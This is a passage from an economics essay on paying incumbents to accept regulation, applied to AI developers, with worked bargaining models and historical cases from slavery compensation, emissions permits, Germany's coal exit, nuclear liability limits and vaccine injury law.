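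They ask which policy is best, not what a developer would charge to accept it, but the model's assumptions affect the price. If the payment is cash, disagreement about harm need not affect the bargain. Suppose regulation would reduce the firm's profit by 30 and the public expects it to prevent 100 in harm. The firm will ask for at least 30, and the public will pay up to 100. If the firm thinks the true harm is only 20, it will think the public is paying too much, but it will still take the money.

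Beliefs about harm do affect the price if the firm would suffer some of the harm itself. Suppose a tenth of any harm falls on the firm, perhaps through its reputation. A firm that shared the public's estimate of 100 would count 10 as a benefit of the rule and accept a payment of 20. A firm that expected harm of 20 would count only 2 and need 28. A firm that expects less harm may also expect the public's alarm to fade, which lowers its estimate of p and raises the payment it demands.

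Disagreement matters much more when the payment is a limit on liability. Suppose the limit would save the firm 500 after a serious accident. A firm that puts the chance of an accident at 1% values the limit at 5, while a public that puts it at 10% expects the limit to cost victims 50, ten times as much. By contrast, the firm values a bonus for safety at more than the public expects it to cost. If the government promises 40 after ten years without an accident, the firm values the promise at 39.6 and the public expects it to cost 36, ignoring interest. An optimistic firm should therefore like a bonus that a pessimistic government finds cheap.

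Paying a firm to accept a test can also cost less than paying it to accept a ban. In the model, the developer is more optimistic than society about how much new evidence will reassure society. Suppose a withdrawal would cost the firm 30. If the firm sees only a 10% chance that the test will end in withdrawal, it expects to lose 3, plus the cost of the test. It should therefore accept the two-stage rule for far less than the 30 it would demand for a ban. The firm will regret the bargain if the test goes badly, so before the test begins, the regulator needs the legal power to order a withdrawal.

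### Several payers and several firms

Bargaining gets harder as the number of parties grows. In 2000 the economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson pointed out that the Coase theorem assumes everyone concerned takes part in the bargaining. If taking part is voluntary, people may stay out and let others pay.

Suppose ten towns would each gain 10 from a rule, and the firm wants 45 to accept it. The towns that attend the negotiation split the cost, and the rest get the rule for free. Five towns are enough, since each would pay 9. But a town's attendance secures the rule only if exactly four others attend, and then the town gains just 1. If five or more others attend, the rule would be adopted without it, and attending costs it between 4.5 and 7.5. If all ten towns reason alike and cannot coordinate, each attends with a probability of about 0.11, and the chance that at least five attend is about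 1 in 400. Any five towns could agree to attend, but each town would rather stay away and let five others pay.

A legislature avoids this problem by taxing all ten towns, which is a good reason for governments rather than volunteers to make side payments. But the firms receiving the money may also have trouble agreeing. According to Deryugina and colleagues, Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva have shown that bargaining reliably reaches the efficient result only when there is a single party on each side. Larger groups can still make deals that leave people better off, but they usually miss part of the possible gain.

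Among the oil companies Libecap and Wiggins studied, groups of four or five could negotiate an agreement, groups of ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to intervene, and larger groups could not agree on anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier AI developers in the United States, which falls roughly between the first two groups, though the comparison is limited because oil fields and AI models are very different.

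Whether a larger number of firms raises or lowers the price depends on how much power each firm has to block the rule. Suppose the rule is worth 100 to the payer, five firms would lose 6 each, and any one of them can block it. Each firm has a reason to become a hold-out, a party that delays its agreement to get a larger payment. If four firms have agreed to accept 6 each on condition that the fifth also agrees, the fifth can ask for up to 76. All five know this, so none wants to sign first.

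Now suppose that no firm has a veto, but each firm's opposition lowers the rule's chance of passing by 0.2. The rule fails if all five oppose it and passes if none do. A firm that drops its opposition raises its own expected loss by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so it will do so for any payment above 1.2. Because each firm ignores the loss it causes the other four, the government can pay all five to drop their opposition for a little over 6 in total, although together they will lose 30.

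Something similar happened when the French mineral water company Vittel, which wanted less nitrate in its water, negotiated separately with 26 farmers near its springs. The remaining farmers' bargaining power fell as their neighbours signed. An attempt to form a union failed because some farmers preferred to act alone. If the firms in the example negotiated through a trade association, they could push the price back up to 30.

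A low price can leave society worse off. With five divided firms, the government could pay about 6 to get them to accept a rule that costs them 30, so it would profit even if the rule were worth only 10 to the public.

A generous payment may also attract new firms. Suppose the government offers 40 to every firm that accepts the rule, and starting a firm that qualifies costs 15. Two newcomers set up just to collect the money, and the bill rises from 40 to 120, which is more than the rule is worth. The government could limit payment to firms that existed before it announced the scheme. Newcomers would then have to comply without compensation, and those that had started for reasons other than the payment would probably complain.

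### When firms want the rule

Paying several firms to accept a rule may cost less than paying one, because the rule also binds each firm's rivals. Suppose a firm that accepted the rule alone would lose 30, of which 10 is the cost of complying and 20 is business lost to competitors that did not comply. If the rule covers every competitor, the firm loses only 10. If the rule also makes customers trust the whole industry, and this is worth 15 to the firm, the firm gains 5 and needs no payment.

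*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes an industry in which all firms would profit if they all automated less. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but the workers it dismisses stop buying things. The lost sales are shared by all N firms in the industry, so each firm bears only 1/N of the loss it causes. All of them therefore automate more than is good for their own profits. A voluntary agreement to stop would collapse because each firm would still do better by automating.

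As long as firms automate some but not all of their tasks, and some automation is worthwhile for the firms as a group, the excess automation is proportional to 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of firms. It reaches half its maximum with two firms, four-fifths with five and nine-tenths with ten. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation, which could benefit owners as well as workers. Their model concerns jobs, not safety, but the same reasoning applies wherever a firm cuts corners because its rivals do. The argument is weaker if some rivals are abroad and not covered by the rule.

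#### A model of regulation as a commitment

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) goes further and shows that AI companies might pay to be regulated. In its model, a creator builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine.

In the simplest version, safety is the product's only quality, and customers pay more for a safer product. The creator first raises safety to a level β₀, at a cost of β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁, at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². The two companies share the product's revenue, which equals β₁. The table gives the results for an equal split.

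| Minimum safety required | Safety after the creator's work | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 from the creator, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |

Without a rule, each company invests too little, because it pays the whole cost of its own work but gets half the revenue. The rule in the second row doubles the product's safety and raises both companies' profits by a third. Each company would pay up to 0.0625 to have the rule.

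The two companies cannot get the same result by promising each other to invest more. Once the creator has raised safety to 0.5, the specialist does best by stopping at 0.75, which earns it 0.3125 instead of 0.25 and leaves the creator with only 0.125. The creator foresees this and invests less. A legal minimum makes the specialist's promise credible, so the companies benefit from it even though it limits their choices.

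In the third row, a weak rule applies only to the specialist. The creator can stop investing because the specialist will have to meet the minimum anyway, and the product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule. The creator's profit rises by almost a third, while the specialist's falls nearly to zero. A creator might therefore campaign for this rule too, so a creator's support for a rule does not show that the rule improves safety.

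The model makes several assumptions that favour regulation, including that customers recognise safety and pay for it and that both companies comply with the law. The companies are also partners in one product, not rivals, so the result does not show that competing developers would pay for a common rule. The general theorem covers only minimums slightly above what the companies would have chosen. In the example, if the creator always does half the work, both companies gain from any required final level between 0.5 and 1.5. Above 1.5 they lose, and a government that wanted more safety would have to impose it or pay them. Still, the model is one possible explanation of why some AI developers call for regulation.

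#### Rules that keep out competitors

George Stigler, the economist who named the Coase theorem, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that an industry with enough political power will use regulation to keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major carrier to start since it was created in 1938.

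A safety rule can have the same effect. Suppose a rule would cost an established firm and a newcomer 30 each, and the newcomer cannot afford it. Without the rule, the newcomer would take 50 of the established firm's profit, so the established firm gains 20 overall and supports the rule without being paid. If customers lose 130 from reduced choice and higher prices, their loss exceeds the public's gain of 100 in safety.

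A government will struggle to tell whether a firm wants to bind its rivals or exclude them. It could test this by proposing to help new firms pay for compliance. The newcomers would still have to meet the standard, so a firm that only fears being undercut by careless rivals should have little objection, while one that hopes to keep newcomers out will probably resist. Paying either kind of firm would waste money, since both already want the rule.

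### Does payment reward harmful activity?

A more general objection to side payments is that they create moral hazard. A firm that expects payment for stopping a harm has a reason to do more of it, as Coase's cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd. The payments also seem unfair, because a firm that took care from the start would get nothing.

The severity of the moral hazard depends on how the payment is calculated. Suppose the government pays a firm 10 for each polluting plant it closes, and a plant costs 6 to build. The firm can build another plant, collect 10 for closing it and make a profit of 4. If the government instead pays a single sum based on the plants that were running two years earlier, a new plant doesn't raise the payment, so the firm has no reason to build it. Most of the government payments that Deryugina and colleagues describe are of this second kind, fixed sums that do not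 rise with each unit of pollution.

The date has to come before firms first had reason to expect a payment, or they will already have built the extra plants. The payment must also be the last one. If the firm sees a 70% chance of a second scheme that will count plants built today, the new plant is worth 7 and the firm will build it, but at any chance below 60% it will not. A government that has already paid twice will have trouble convincing anyone that it won't pay again.

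A payment tied to the past is still unfair if it depends on how much a firm used to pollute, because the dirtiest firms get more than those that cleaned up early. The government can reduce this unfairness by basing the payment on past output instead, so that clean and dirty plants with the same output receive the same amount. But a dirty plant has more to lose from the rule, so if its owner can block the rule, an equal payment may not be enough to win the owner's consent.

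## Compensation in money and permits

If the theory is right, incumbents who would lose only money should be easier to compensate than those who would also lose power, and incumbents in general should accept less when the government could act without their agreement. Governments have tried paying incumbents when abolishing slavery, limiting pollution and closing coal plants.

### Slave-owners in Britain and the United States

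In 1833 the British Parliament abolished slavery in the West Indies and most other colonies, ending the owners' legal claim to about 800,000 people. It compensated the owners but not the people they had enslaved. The owners received £20 million, 40% of government spending that year, according to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024).

The Act also compensated the owners with labour. It freed children under six at once but forced adults to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", for up to 45 hours a week without pay. The people harmed by slavery therefore had to provide part of their former owners' compensation.

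By 1833 the owners had lost some of their power to obstruct abolition. The Reform Act of 1832 had removed many pro-slavery members from Parliament, as The Week's *How slavery was finally abolished across the British Empire* notes, and a large revolt in Jamaica had shown that slavery was dangerous to maintain. But the owners still dominated the colonial legislatures, so Parliament withheld each colony's share of the compensation until the colony had passed laws to carry out the Abolition Act.

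The cash covered less than half of the £45 million at which officials valued the enslaved people. Owners took it because Parliament could have freed the enslaved people anyway and paid less. Abolition held and the owners kept the cash, but they lost some of the labour they had been promised. Apprenticeship, which was supposed to bind field workers until 1840, ended on 31 July 1838 after protests in Britain and the colonies.

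Abraham Lincoln tried to buy the same change from the border states, the slave states that had stayed in the Union during the Civil War. He started in the autumn of 1861 with Delaware, which had fewer than 2,000 enslaved people. He drafted bills to abolish slavery gradually and compensate the owners with federal money, but his allies met so much opposition that they never introduced them, according to the historian John Hope Franklin, quoted on the website Mr. Lincoln and Freedom.

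In March 1862 Lincoln asked Congress to offer financial help to any state that adopted gradual abolition. Congress passed a resolution to that effect, but no border state accepted. On 12 July he called the border-state members of Congress to the White House and read them an address, *The President to Congressional Representatives from the Border States*. He argued that the war would destroy slavery in their states by "friction and abrasion" and leave the owners with nothing. They rejected his plan by twenty to eight (Ball 2013, *Appeal to Border-State Representatives for Compensated Emancipation*).

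The majority gave its reasons in a letter (Calvert and Menzies, *Border State Congressmen to Abraham Lincoln*). The signatories objected to the price, because Congress had just freed the enslaved people of Washington, D.C., for an average of $300 each, which they called far below the "real worth" of those freed. They also thought the country could not afford the plan, which they estimated would cost $359 million, plus almost $120 million to deport the people it freed.

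Price alone is not a convincing explanation. Almost two-thirds of the people in that estimate lived in Virginia and Tennessee, most of which had joined the rebellion. For Kentucky, Maryland, Missouri and Delaware, the cost at $300 a person was about $129 million. Lincoln had calculated that 87 days of war spending would pay for everyone enslaved in those four states and Washington at $400 a person. He had offered Delaware about $400 a person, and it still refused. British slave owners had accepted less than half of the official valuation.

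The signatories also complained that nobody had provided the money. When a Kentucky senator proposed setting aside $500,000, the Senate voted him down by a large majority. The signatories described the commitment problem when they wrote, "We cannot trust any thing to the contingencies of future legislation." They promised to take the plan seriously if Congress put enough money at the President's disposal. That same day, Lincoln sent Congress a draft bill, printed in *Message from President Lincoln*, that would have required the President to pay any state that abolished slavery. Congress did not pass it, so nobody knows whether the signatories would have kept their promise.

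Their expectations about the war mattered too. They were sure that their states would stay in the Union, and believed that the rebellion would weaken if the government promised to leave slavery alone. They expected a Union victory to restore the old constitution with slavery intact. They therefore thought owners could refuse compensation and keep their slaves, while Lincoln thought owners who refused would lose their slaves and get nothing in return.

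He was right, but he had trouble making the threat believable. In the spring, some border-state members had claimed to read his offer as a threat of compulsory abolition, and Lincoln met them to say it was not, according to Mr. Lincoln and Freedom. He needed their loyalty, and most people then read the Constitution as leaving slavery to the states. Even his Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 did not apply to the border states. Slave owners in Washington lacked that protection because Congress governed the city directly, and Congress abolished slavery there with compensation to the owners.

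Finally, the letter objected to "a radical change of our social system". Border-state owners lived alongside the people they enslaved and led a society built on slavery, so abolition threatened their standing as well as their wealth. This resembles the political replacement effect. By contrast, about half of the £20 million went to people who lived in Britain and would never have to live or vote alongside the people Parliament had freed. Slave-ownership was still widespread, and researchers at University College London have documented awards to 46,000 owners, according to REF, the British assessment of university research.

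Delaware is the best evidence for this explanation, because it had too few enslaved people for money to have been the main obstacle. The letter is weaker evidence, because politicians had good reason to hide their motives. Those who feared for the social order could talk about the Treasury instead, and those who wanted a higher price could talk about principle. Maryland and Missouri abolished slavery before the war ended, and the Thirteenth Amendment ended it in Kentucky and Delaware in December 1865. Abolition brought no compensation to the owners or to the people they had enslaved.

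### Sulphur dioxide allowances

American power companies that burned coal once faced loose limits or none on their emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. In 1990 Congress capped their total emissions at about 9 million tons a year from 2000, roughly half the 1980 level. Companies had to cover each ton they emitted with a tradable permit, called an allowance.

The government gave nearly all of the allowances to the companies. Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, write that people expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year. Schmalensee had helped prepare the administration's proposal and negotiate it with the Senate, so he knew the bargaining firsthand but was not a neutral observer.

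Three politicians had blocked earlier bills. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the responsible House committee, mainly wanted to protect carmakers from stricter exhaust standards. Robert Byrd, who led the Senate's Democrats, came from West Virginia, which mined high-sulphur coal. President Reagan opposed environmental regulation in general. By 1989 George H. W. Bush, who had promised to be "the Environmental President", had succeeded Reagan, and George Mitchell of Maine, who had long wanted acid rain controls, had replaced Byrd.

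#### How Congress divided the allowances

The basic formula multiplied a plant's average fuel use in 1985–87 by a standard emissions rate. From 1995 to 1999, when the programme covered only the 263 dirtiest generating units, the rate was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu). A unit that had burned 10 trillion Btu of coal a year would get 12,500 allowances. From 2000 the rate was 1.2 pounds, or the plant's actual 1985 rate if that was lower, so the same dirty unit would get about 6,000. Because the formula used fuel data from the 1980s, a company could not get more allowances by burning more coal.

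Legislators then added about 30 provisions for the second phase, many of them for particular states or companies. Quentin Burdick, who chaired the Senate environment committee, obtained extra allowances for five plants in his own state, North Dakota. Another provision gave Florida up to 40,000 more allowances a year. Congress also included a "ratchet" that scaled down almost every allocation to keep the total within the cap. The ratchet cut them by 9.6%, although most negotiators had expected less than 5%.

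Joskow and Schmalensee found that, in the second phase, states with dirty plants received fewer allowances than a simple formula would have given them. If the allowances were meant to buy off the strongest opponents, these states should have received more. The study compared each state's allocation with the average of three simpler schemes. West Virginia received 18% less than that average and Pennsylvania 14% less, while California received three times as much. Plants that were already clean received 864,000 allowances a year, although they had been emitting only 363,000 tons.

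One reason is that there were more clean states than dirty ones. Congress never voted on the allocation separately, but Joskow and Schmalensee simulated such votes by assuming members would support whatever gave their states more. In those simulations, the actual allocation beat the plausible alternatives. Large states with close elections also did well, though Joskow and Schmalensee could not tell from the data which kind of political influence mattered most.

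Some dirty states may have preferred other payments. Ohio, Indiana and Illinois shared an extra 200,000 allowances a year in the first phase. Congress also set aside 3.5 million allowances for companies that installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke and so let a plant keep burning high-sulphur coal. This helped protect mining jobs. Byrd's plan to support miners who lost their jobs failed by a single vote. Congress authorised $250 million for a smaller scheme for displaced workers of all kinds, but the scheme had spent less than $29 million by May 1995.

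The free allowances therefore seem to have served more to build a broad majority than to compensate the biggest losers. High-sulphur coal states had a strong bargaining position as long as Byrd and Dingell could keep a bill from a vote. Once a bill was likely to pass anyway, other states had little reason to compensate the coal states in exchange for their consent.

#### The cap survived, but the allowances lost their value

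The cap worked well. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 5.1 million in 2010, and that almost every company complied. But about a third of the early reduction came from railway deregulation, which had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana.

The payment was less durable. Under the 1990 law, allowances were not property, so Congress could cancel them without compensating anyone. Congress never did, but they lost almost all their value anyway. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a stricter rule that relied on the same allowances, and their price rose above $1,200 a ton. North Carolina and others sued, partly because trading between states could leave some states with their neighbours' pollution. On 11 July 2008 a federal court struck the rule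 down, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The agency's replacement set separate limits for each state, which left little use for the national allowances, and in 2012 they sold for $0.56.

The allowances that companies had saved by cutting their emissions early lost most of their value. The holders could not protect them from a court and an agency that were trying to solve a different problem, even though tradable rights are supposed to be safer because many holders will defend them.

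### Carbon permits and windfall profits

A government that gives away permits has to decide how many are enough. Bovenberg and Goulder (2001), in *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies*, estimated this number for carbon dioxide with a model of the American economy. In their permit scheme, suppliers of coal, oil and gas need permits for the carbon in the fuel they sell, and emissions fall by about 18%.

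If the government sells all the permits and uses the money to cut income tax, the coal industry's shares lose 28% of their value, and oil and gas producers' shares lose 5%. To prevent these losses, the government needs to give away only 4.3% of the coal industry's permits and 15% of the oil and gas industry's.

Only a small share of the permits is needed because customers bear most of the cost. Coal companies in the model pass on more than 90% of it in higher prices, even in the short run. They have to buy permits worth $119 billion but lose only $4.9 billion in share value, so getting about 4% of the permits free covers their loss. If the government gives away all the permits, coal companies' shares rise by about 1,000%. Giving away permits also raises the cost to the economy, because it leaves the government less money for tax cuts. Leaving out the benefits of cleaner air and a more stable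 climate, that cost is $60 per ton of carbon dioxide if the government sells every permit, $64 if it gives away just enough to protect fuel suppliers, and $95 if it gives them all away.

These estimates leave out some losers. Oil refiners and electricity companies do not need permits in the model and so receive none, but their shares still fall by about 5%. The model also assumes that workers can change industries freely, so it cannot be used to estimate what an unemployed miner would need. The percentages depend on the pollutant and the size of the cut, but a government might overpay for cuts in other pollutants as well as carbon. Bovenberg, Goulder and Gurney (2003), in *Efficiency Costs of Meeting Industry-Distributional Constraints Under Environmental Permits and Taxes*, found that the Bush administration's proposed Clear Skies plan for sulphur dioxide would have given away more permits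 than were needed to preserve profits.

The European Union gave away far more when it began carbon trading in 2005. Its rules required governments to hand out at least 95% of permits free in the first three years and at least 90% from 2008 to 2012. In the 1990s, industry had helped defeat a European carbon tax, which any government could veto. Carbon trading needed only a qualified majority, so no company or country could block it alone, but governments still wanted industry's support.

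Power companies raised their prices even though their permits were free. Suppose a coal plant emits a tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour it generates, and a permit to emit a tonne sells for €20. The plant can sell a permit for every megawatt-hour it doesn't generate, so it will generate only if the price of electricity covers the €20 as well as the coal. When plants like this set the market price, customers pay for permits that cost the company nothing.

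The economists Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on between 60% and 100% of the permit price. In 2008 the consultancy Point Carbon forecast windfall profits of €23 billion to €71 billion over five years for power companies in five countries. WWF, an environmental group that wanted governments to sell the permits, had commissioned the forecast. The carbon price later fell well below the level Point Carbon had assumed. The evidence that companies passed on the cost is stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of their total profit.

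Bovenberg and Goulder's 4.3% and 15% are not directly comparable with Europe's 95%, because fuel suppliers receive the permits in their model, while power stations and factories received them in Europe. But the same reasoning applies to any company that can pass on its costs. European governments overpaid power companies because the governments treated the whole value of the permits as a loss to the companies. This mattered less in the American sulphur programme, because in 1990 regulators set electricity prices according to companies' costs, and lawmakers assumed that customers would get the benefit of free allowances.

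The European rule has stayed in force, and governments have since given companies fewer free permits. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits. Manufacturers that compete with foreign firms have kept many free permits, on the grounds that they cannot raise prices as easily.

### Germany's coal exit

In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal-fired electricity by 2038. It promised €2.6 billion to RWE, which mines and burns lignite (soft brown coal) in the Rhineland, and €1.75 billion to LEAG, which does the same in the east. In return, the companies agreed to a timetable of closures and gave up their right to challenge it in court or before international arbitrators.

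The companies could not have stopped the law, but they could have sued. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court had ruled that nuclear operators were entitled to some compensation for closing their plants. The payments to RWE and LEAG were therefore partly side payments and partly the settlement of a possible legal claim. The governments of the coal regions could also cause political trouble, and the federal government promised those regions up to €40 billion in investment.

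The government used auctions for plants that burn hard coal. Each owner named the payment it would accept to close, and the lowest bids generally won. Owners that waited too long risked an order to close without compensation. In the first auction, in 2020, the government was willing to pay up to €165,000 per megawatt, but the winners accepted about €66,000 on average. Competition made it harder for owners to overstate their losses. The government negotiated directly with the lignite companies, which were too few to compete in an auction.

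The European Commission, which must approve large subsidies by member states, opened an investigation into the lignite payments in 2021. It doubted whether the companies should be paid for profits they might have earned far into the future. Environmental groups argued that many of the plants would have closed early anyway. A lignite plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so when the European carbon price rose from about €25 to more than €80 between 2020 and early 2022, each megawatt-hour cost roughly €55 more to produce. If a plant would have closed in 2030 without the law, its owner loses nothing when the law closes it that year.

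Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made gas scarce and lignite profitable again, and Germany kept two of RWE's units open until 2024. A forecast of the companies' losses would have differed greatly between 2020, early 2022 and late 2022. The closure timetable nevertheless remained in place, and in October 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning lignite by 2030, eight years early, without asking for more money. This suggests that RWE expected little profit from lignite in the 2030s, though the agreement also let it keep mining under the disputed village of Lützerath.

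The Commission approved RWE's payment in 2023. In 2024, it agreed with the German government on a different arrangement for LEAG, which would receive about €1.2 billion for fixed costs, such as restoring the mines and supporting workers. LEAG would receive the remaining €550 million only if later market conditions showed that its plants would have stayed profitable. The government therefore doesn't have to estimate the loss in advance, but LEAG has to trust a calculation that officials will make years later.

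### What the cases have in common

Paying incumbents worked when they stood to lose mainly money, someone could estimate the loss, and the government could credibly have acted without their agreement.

| Incumbents | What they stood to lose | Could officials estimate the loss? | Could the government have acted without them? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave-owners, 1833 | Wealth | Yes, from market prices | Yes | Accepted |
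| Border-state slave-owners, 1862 | Wealth and social position | Yes, from market prices | Not by ordinary law | Refused |
| American power companies, 1990 | Cost of cutting emissions | Roughly | Yes, after 1988 | Rule passed |
| European power companies, 2005 | Permit costs, mostly passed on | Yes, but governments overpaid | Yes, by qualified majority | Rule passed |
| German lignite companies, 2020 | Future profits | Only by forecasting prices | Yes, at the risk of lawsuits | Accepted |

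Measuring owners' losses accurately seems to matter least for getting their consent. Officials could estimate slaveholders' losses about as well in Kentucky as in Jamaica, and Germany reached a deal without knowing what its lignite plants would earn. A poor estimate mainly makes the government pay too much. The effects of the other two conditions are hard to separate, because the border-state owners were the only group that feared for their social position and the only one the government could not lawfully compel.

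A credible threat also makes the payment's effect harder to judge. If Parliament could have abolished slavery without paying, the £20 million may have bought only speed and cooperation. The same doubt applies to the free permits. Payment was most needed where the government could not act alone, and it failed in the one such case discussed here.

Five well-known episodes, picked because their outcomes are known, cannot show how often payment works, and a different selection might show a different pattern. Historians remember large deals and dramatic refusals, but a minister's offer that a company quietly turned down may leave no record.

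Systematic research is most advanced on coal. Lola Nacke and colleagues reported in 2024 that more than half of the countries that had pledged to phase out coal power had plans to compensate companies, workers or regions, and that the total exceeded $200 billion. Countries with more ambitious pledges paid more. That fits the idea that compensation makes difficult reforms possible, but governments with ambitious plans may also be richer or more willing to spend. Pledges also don't show that plants have closed. In Spain, Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino found that the governing Socialists gained votes in coal-mining areas after agreeing on support for miners and their towns. Their study is better evidence of cause and effect because it compares those areas with similar ones that had no mines, but it measures voters' consent, not companies'.

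## Liability limits exchanged for regulation: nuclear power, vaccines and tobacco

Congress has sometimes offered companies limits on liability instead of money or permits. It granted such limits to nuclear power companies in 1957 and to vaccine makers in 1986, and both are still in force. In 1997 the tobacco companies agreed to regulation and enormous payments in return for similar protection, but Congress never passed the law that the deal required.

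### Nuclear power

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors under federal licence. The companies hesitated because an accident could cost more than they owned and more than any insurer would cover. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, utilities and equipment makers expressed "a categorical unwillingness" to take part unless Congress limited their liability. Chief Justice Burger recounted this in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), in which the Supreme Court upheld the limit Congress had set.

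Congress had set that limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the total that victims of an accident could recover at $560 million. Private insurers would provide $60 million, all the cover they had available, and the government the other $500 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool. Every owner of a large reactor must now contribute if an accident, wherever it happens, costs more than the insurance on the site.

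| Year | Insurance on the site | Contributions from all reactor owners | Federal government | Limit per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | None | $16.3 billion |

The government's share for large reactors ended in November 1982, when the 80th one received its licence and the pool became big enough to replace that share. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that each of 95 reactors would owe up to $165.9 million, including a 5% surcharge, but no more than $24.7 million in any year. Victims of a very large accident might therefore wait more than six years for the whole sum. For damages above the limit, they would depend on Congress to approve more money.

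In return for the liability limit, the companies must waive most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence. But the companies had already accepted federal licensing in 1954, so the limit mainly encouraged them to enter the industry. The government wanted reactors, and the companies could have chosen not to build them. This makes the limit an imperfect example of a side payment.

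Congress meant the Act to last ten years, while the industry was young. It has renewed the Act five times, most recently in 2024, and the authority to cover new reactors now runs to the end of 2065. A reactor that already has cover keeps it for as long as it operates, even if Congress lets the Act expire. This largely removes the commitment problem for a company that has spent billions on a plant. But companies considering new plants depend on renewal, and the industry still calls the liability limit a precondition for building them.

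#### How large is the subsidy?

So far the limit has not reduced any victim's compensation. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well within the $160 million of insurance on the site. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the far worse Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 caused more than $200 billion in damage. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors on one site would be limited to $47.8 billion.

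The limit is a subsidy because companies would otherwise have to buy more insurance or bear more risk. Its value depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody knows well. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at up to $33 million (in 2001 dollars) per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that estimate in 1998 and got about a tenth as much. Both pairs extrapolated from the premiums that operators pay for the risks they insure to the value of covering the remaining risks.

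Heyes later disowned both figures. In *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (Regulation, 2002), he pointed out that the method works only if insurers know the true risk and price it correctly. He thought insurers knew no more about the risk than anyone else.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* instead used engineering studies of accidents to estimate about $600,000 per reactor per year. Even ten times as much would add only 1% to the cost of power from a new plant. The estimate is hard to check. The office's example, a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, averages only $15,000 a year, so most of the $600,000 presumably comes from smaller accidents. The office warns against treating the result as precise.

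For the 103 reactors operating in 2002, the estimates range from about $60 million to about $3.4 billion a year. That range is too wide to tell whether the public got a good price. The low figure also weakens the industry's case for a liability limit, because companies that would pay so little for full cover should not need a limit to build reactors. They might still need one if no insurer would sell full cover at close to the expected cost.

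#### Does the limit make reactors less safe?

A company that does not have to pay for all the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. A federal trial court accepted this argument in the Duke Power case and found that the Act encouraged irresponsibility. The Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice Burger observed that the limit did not change the licensing process and that the utility itself might suffer the largest loss in an accident. The Three Mile Island accident supports his second point, since the clean-up cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what the insurers paid out.

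His argument is weaker for a catastrophe. Suppose an accident at a company's only reactor does $10 billion of damage to the public. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The company responsible therefore pays about 1% of the damage. The pool gives the other owners a strong interest in one another's safety, but they lack a regulator's inspection powers.

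Heyes concludes that the limit shifts the burden of preventing accidents from liability to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he doubts that regulators can carry it. He quotes an economist who testified in a Canadian case over a similar limit that the regulated utility Ontario Hydro still had discretion over safety and looked for cheaper alternatives to spending on it. There is little direct evidence either way. But a government that limits liability in exchange for regulation weakens one of its own safeguards, so the regulation has to be good enough to replace it.

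### Vaccines

In the early 1980s parents began to sue over injuries they blamed on DPT, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. Two of its three American makers left the market. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Makers that stayed in the vaccine business raised their prices, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*.

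Congress responded with the *National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986*. A family that believes a vaccine injured a child must first claim from a federal fund, but does not have to show that the maker was at fault. The government publishes a table of vaccines, injuries and time periods. If a listed injury appears within the listed period, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it unless somebody shows another cause. Outside the table, the family must prove causation, as American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* explains.

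Families can reject the fund's decision and sue the maker. LSU Law Center's *The Vaccine Compensation Act* calls this a major flaw because makers can still face lawsuits. But the statute also protects makers from claims over unavoidable side effects if they prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court read this as barring claims that a maker should have designed a safer vaccine, which left families very few grounds to sue.

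In return, makers took on new duties to keep records of how they made and tested each batch, tell the government promptly if a test reveals a danger, and report injuries that follow vaccination. These duties cost little compared with the lawsuits, so makers had no strong reason to resist them.

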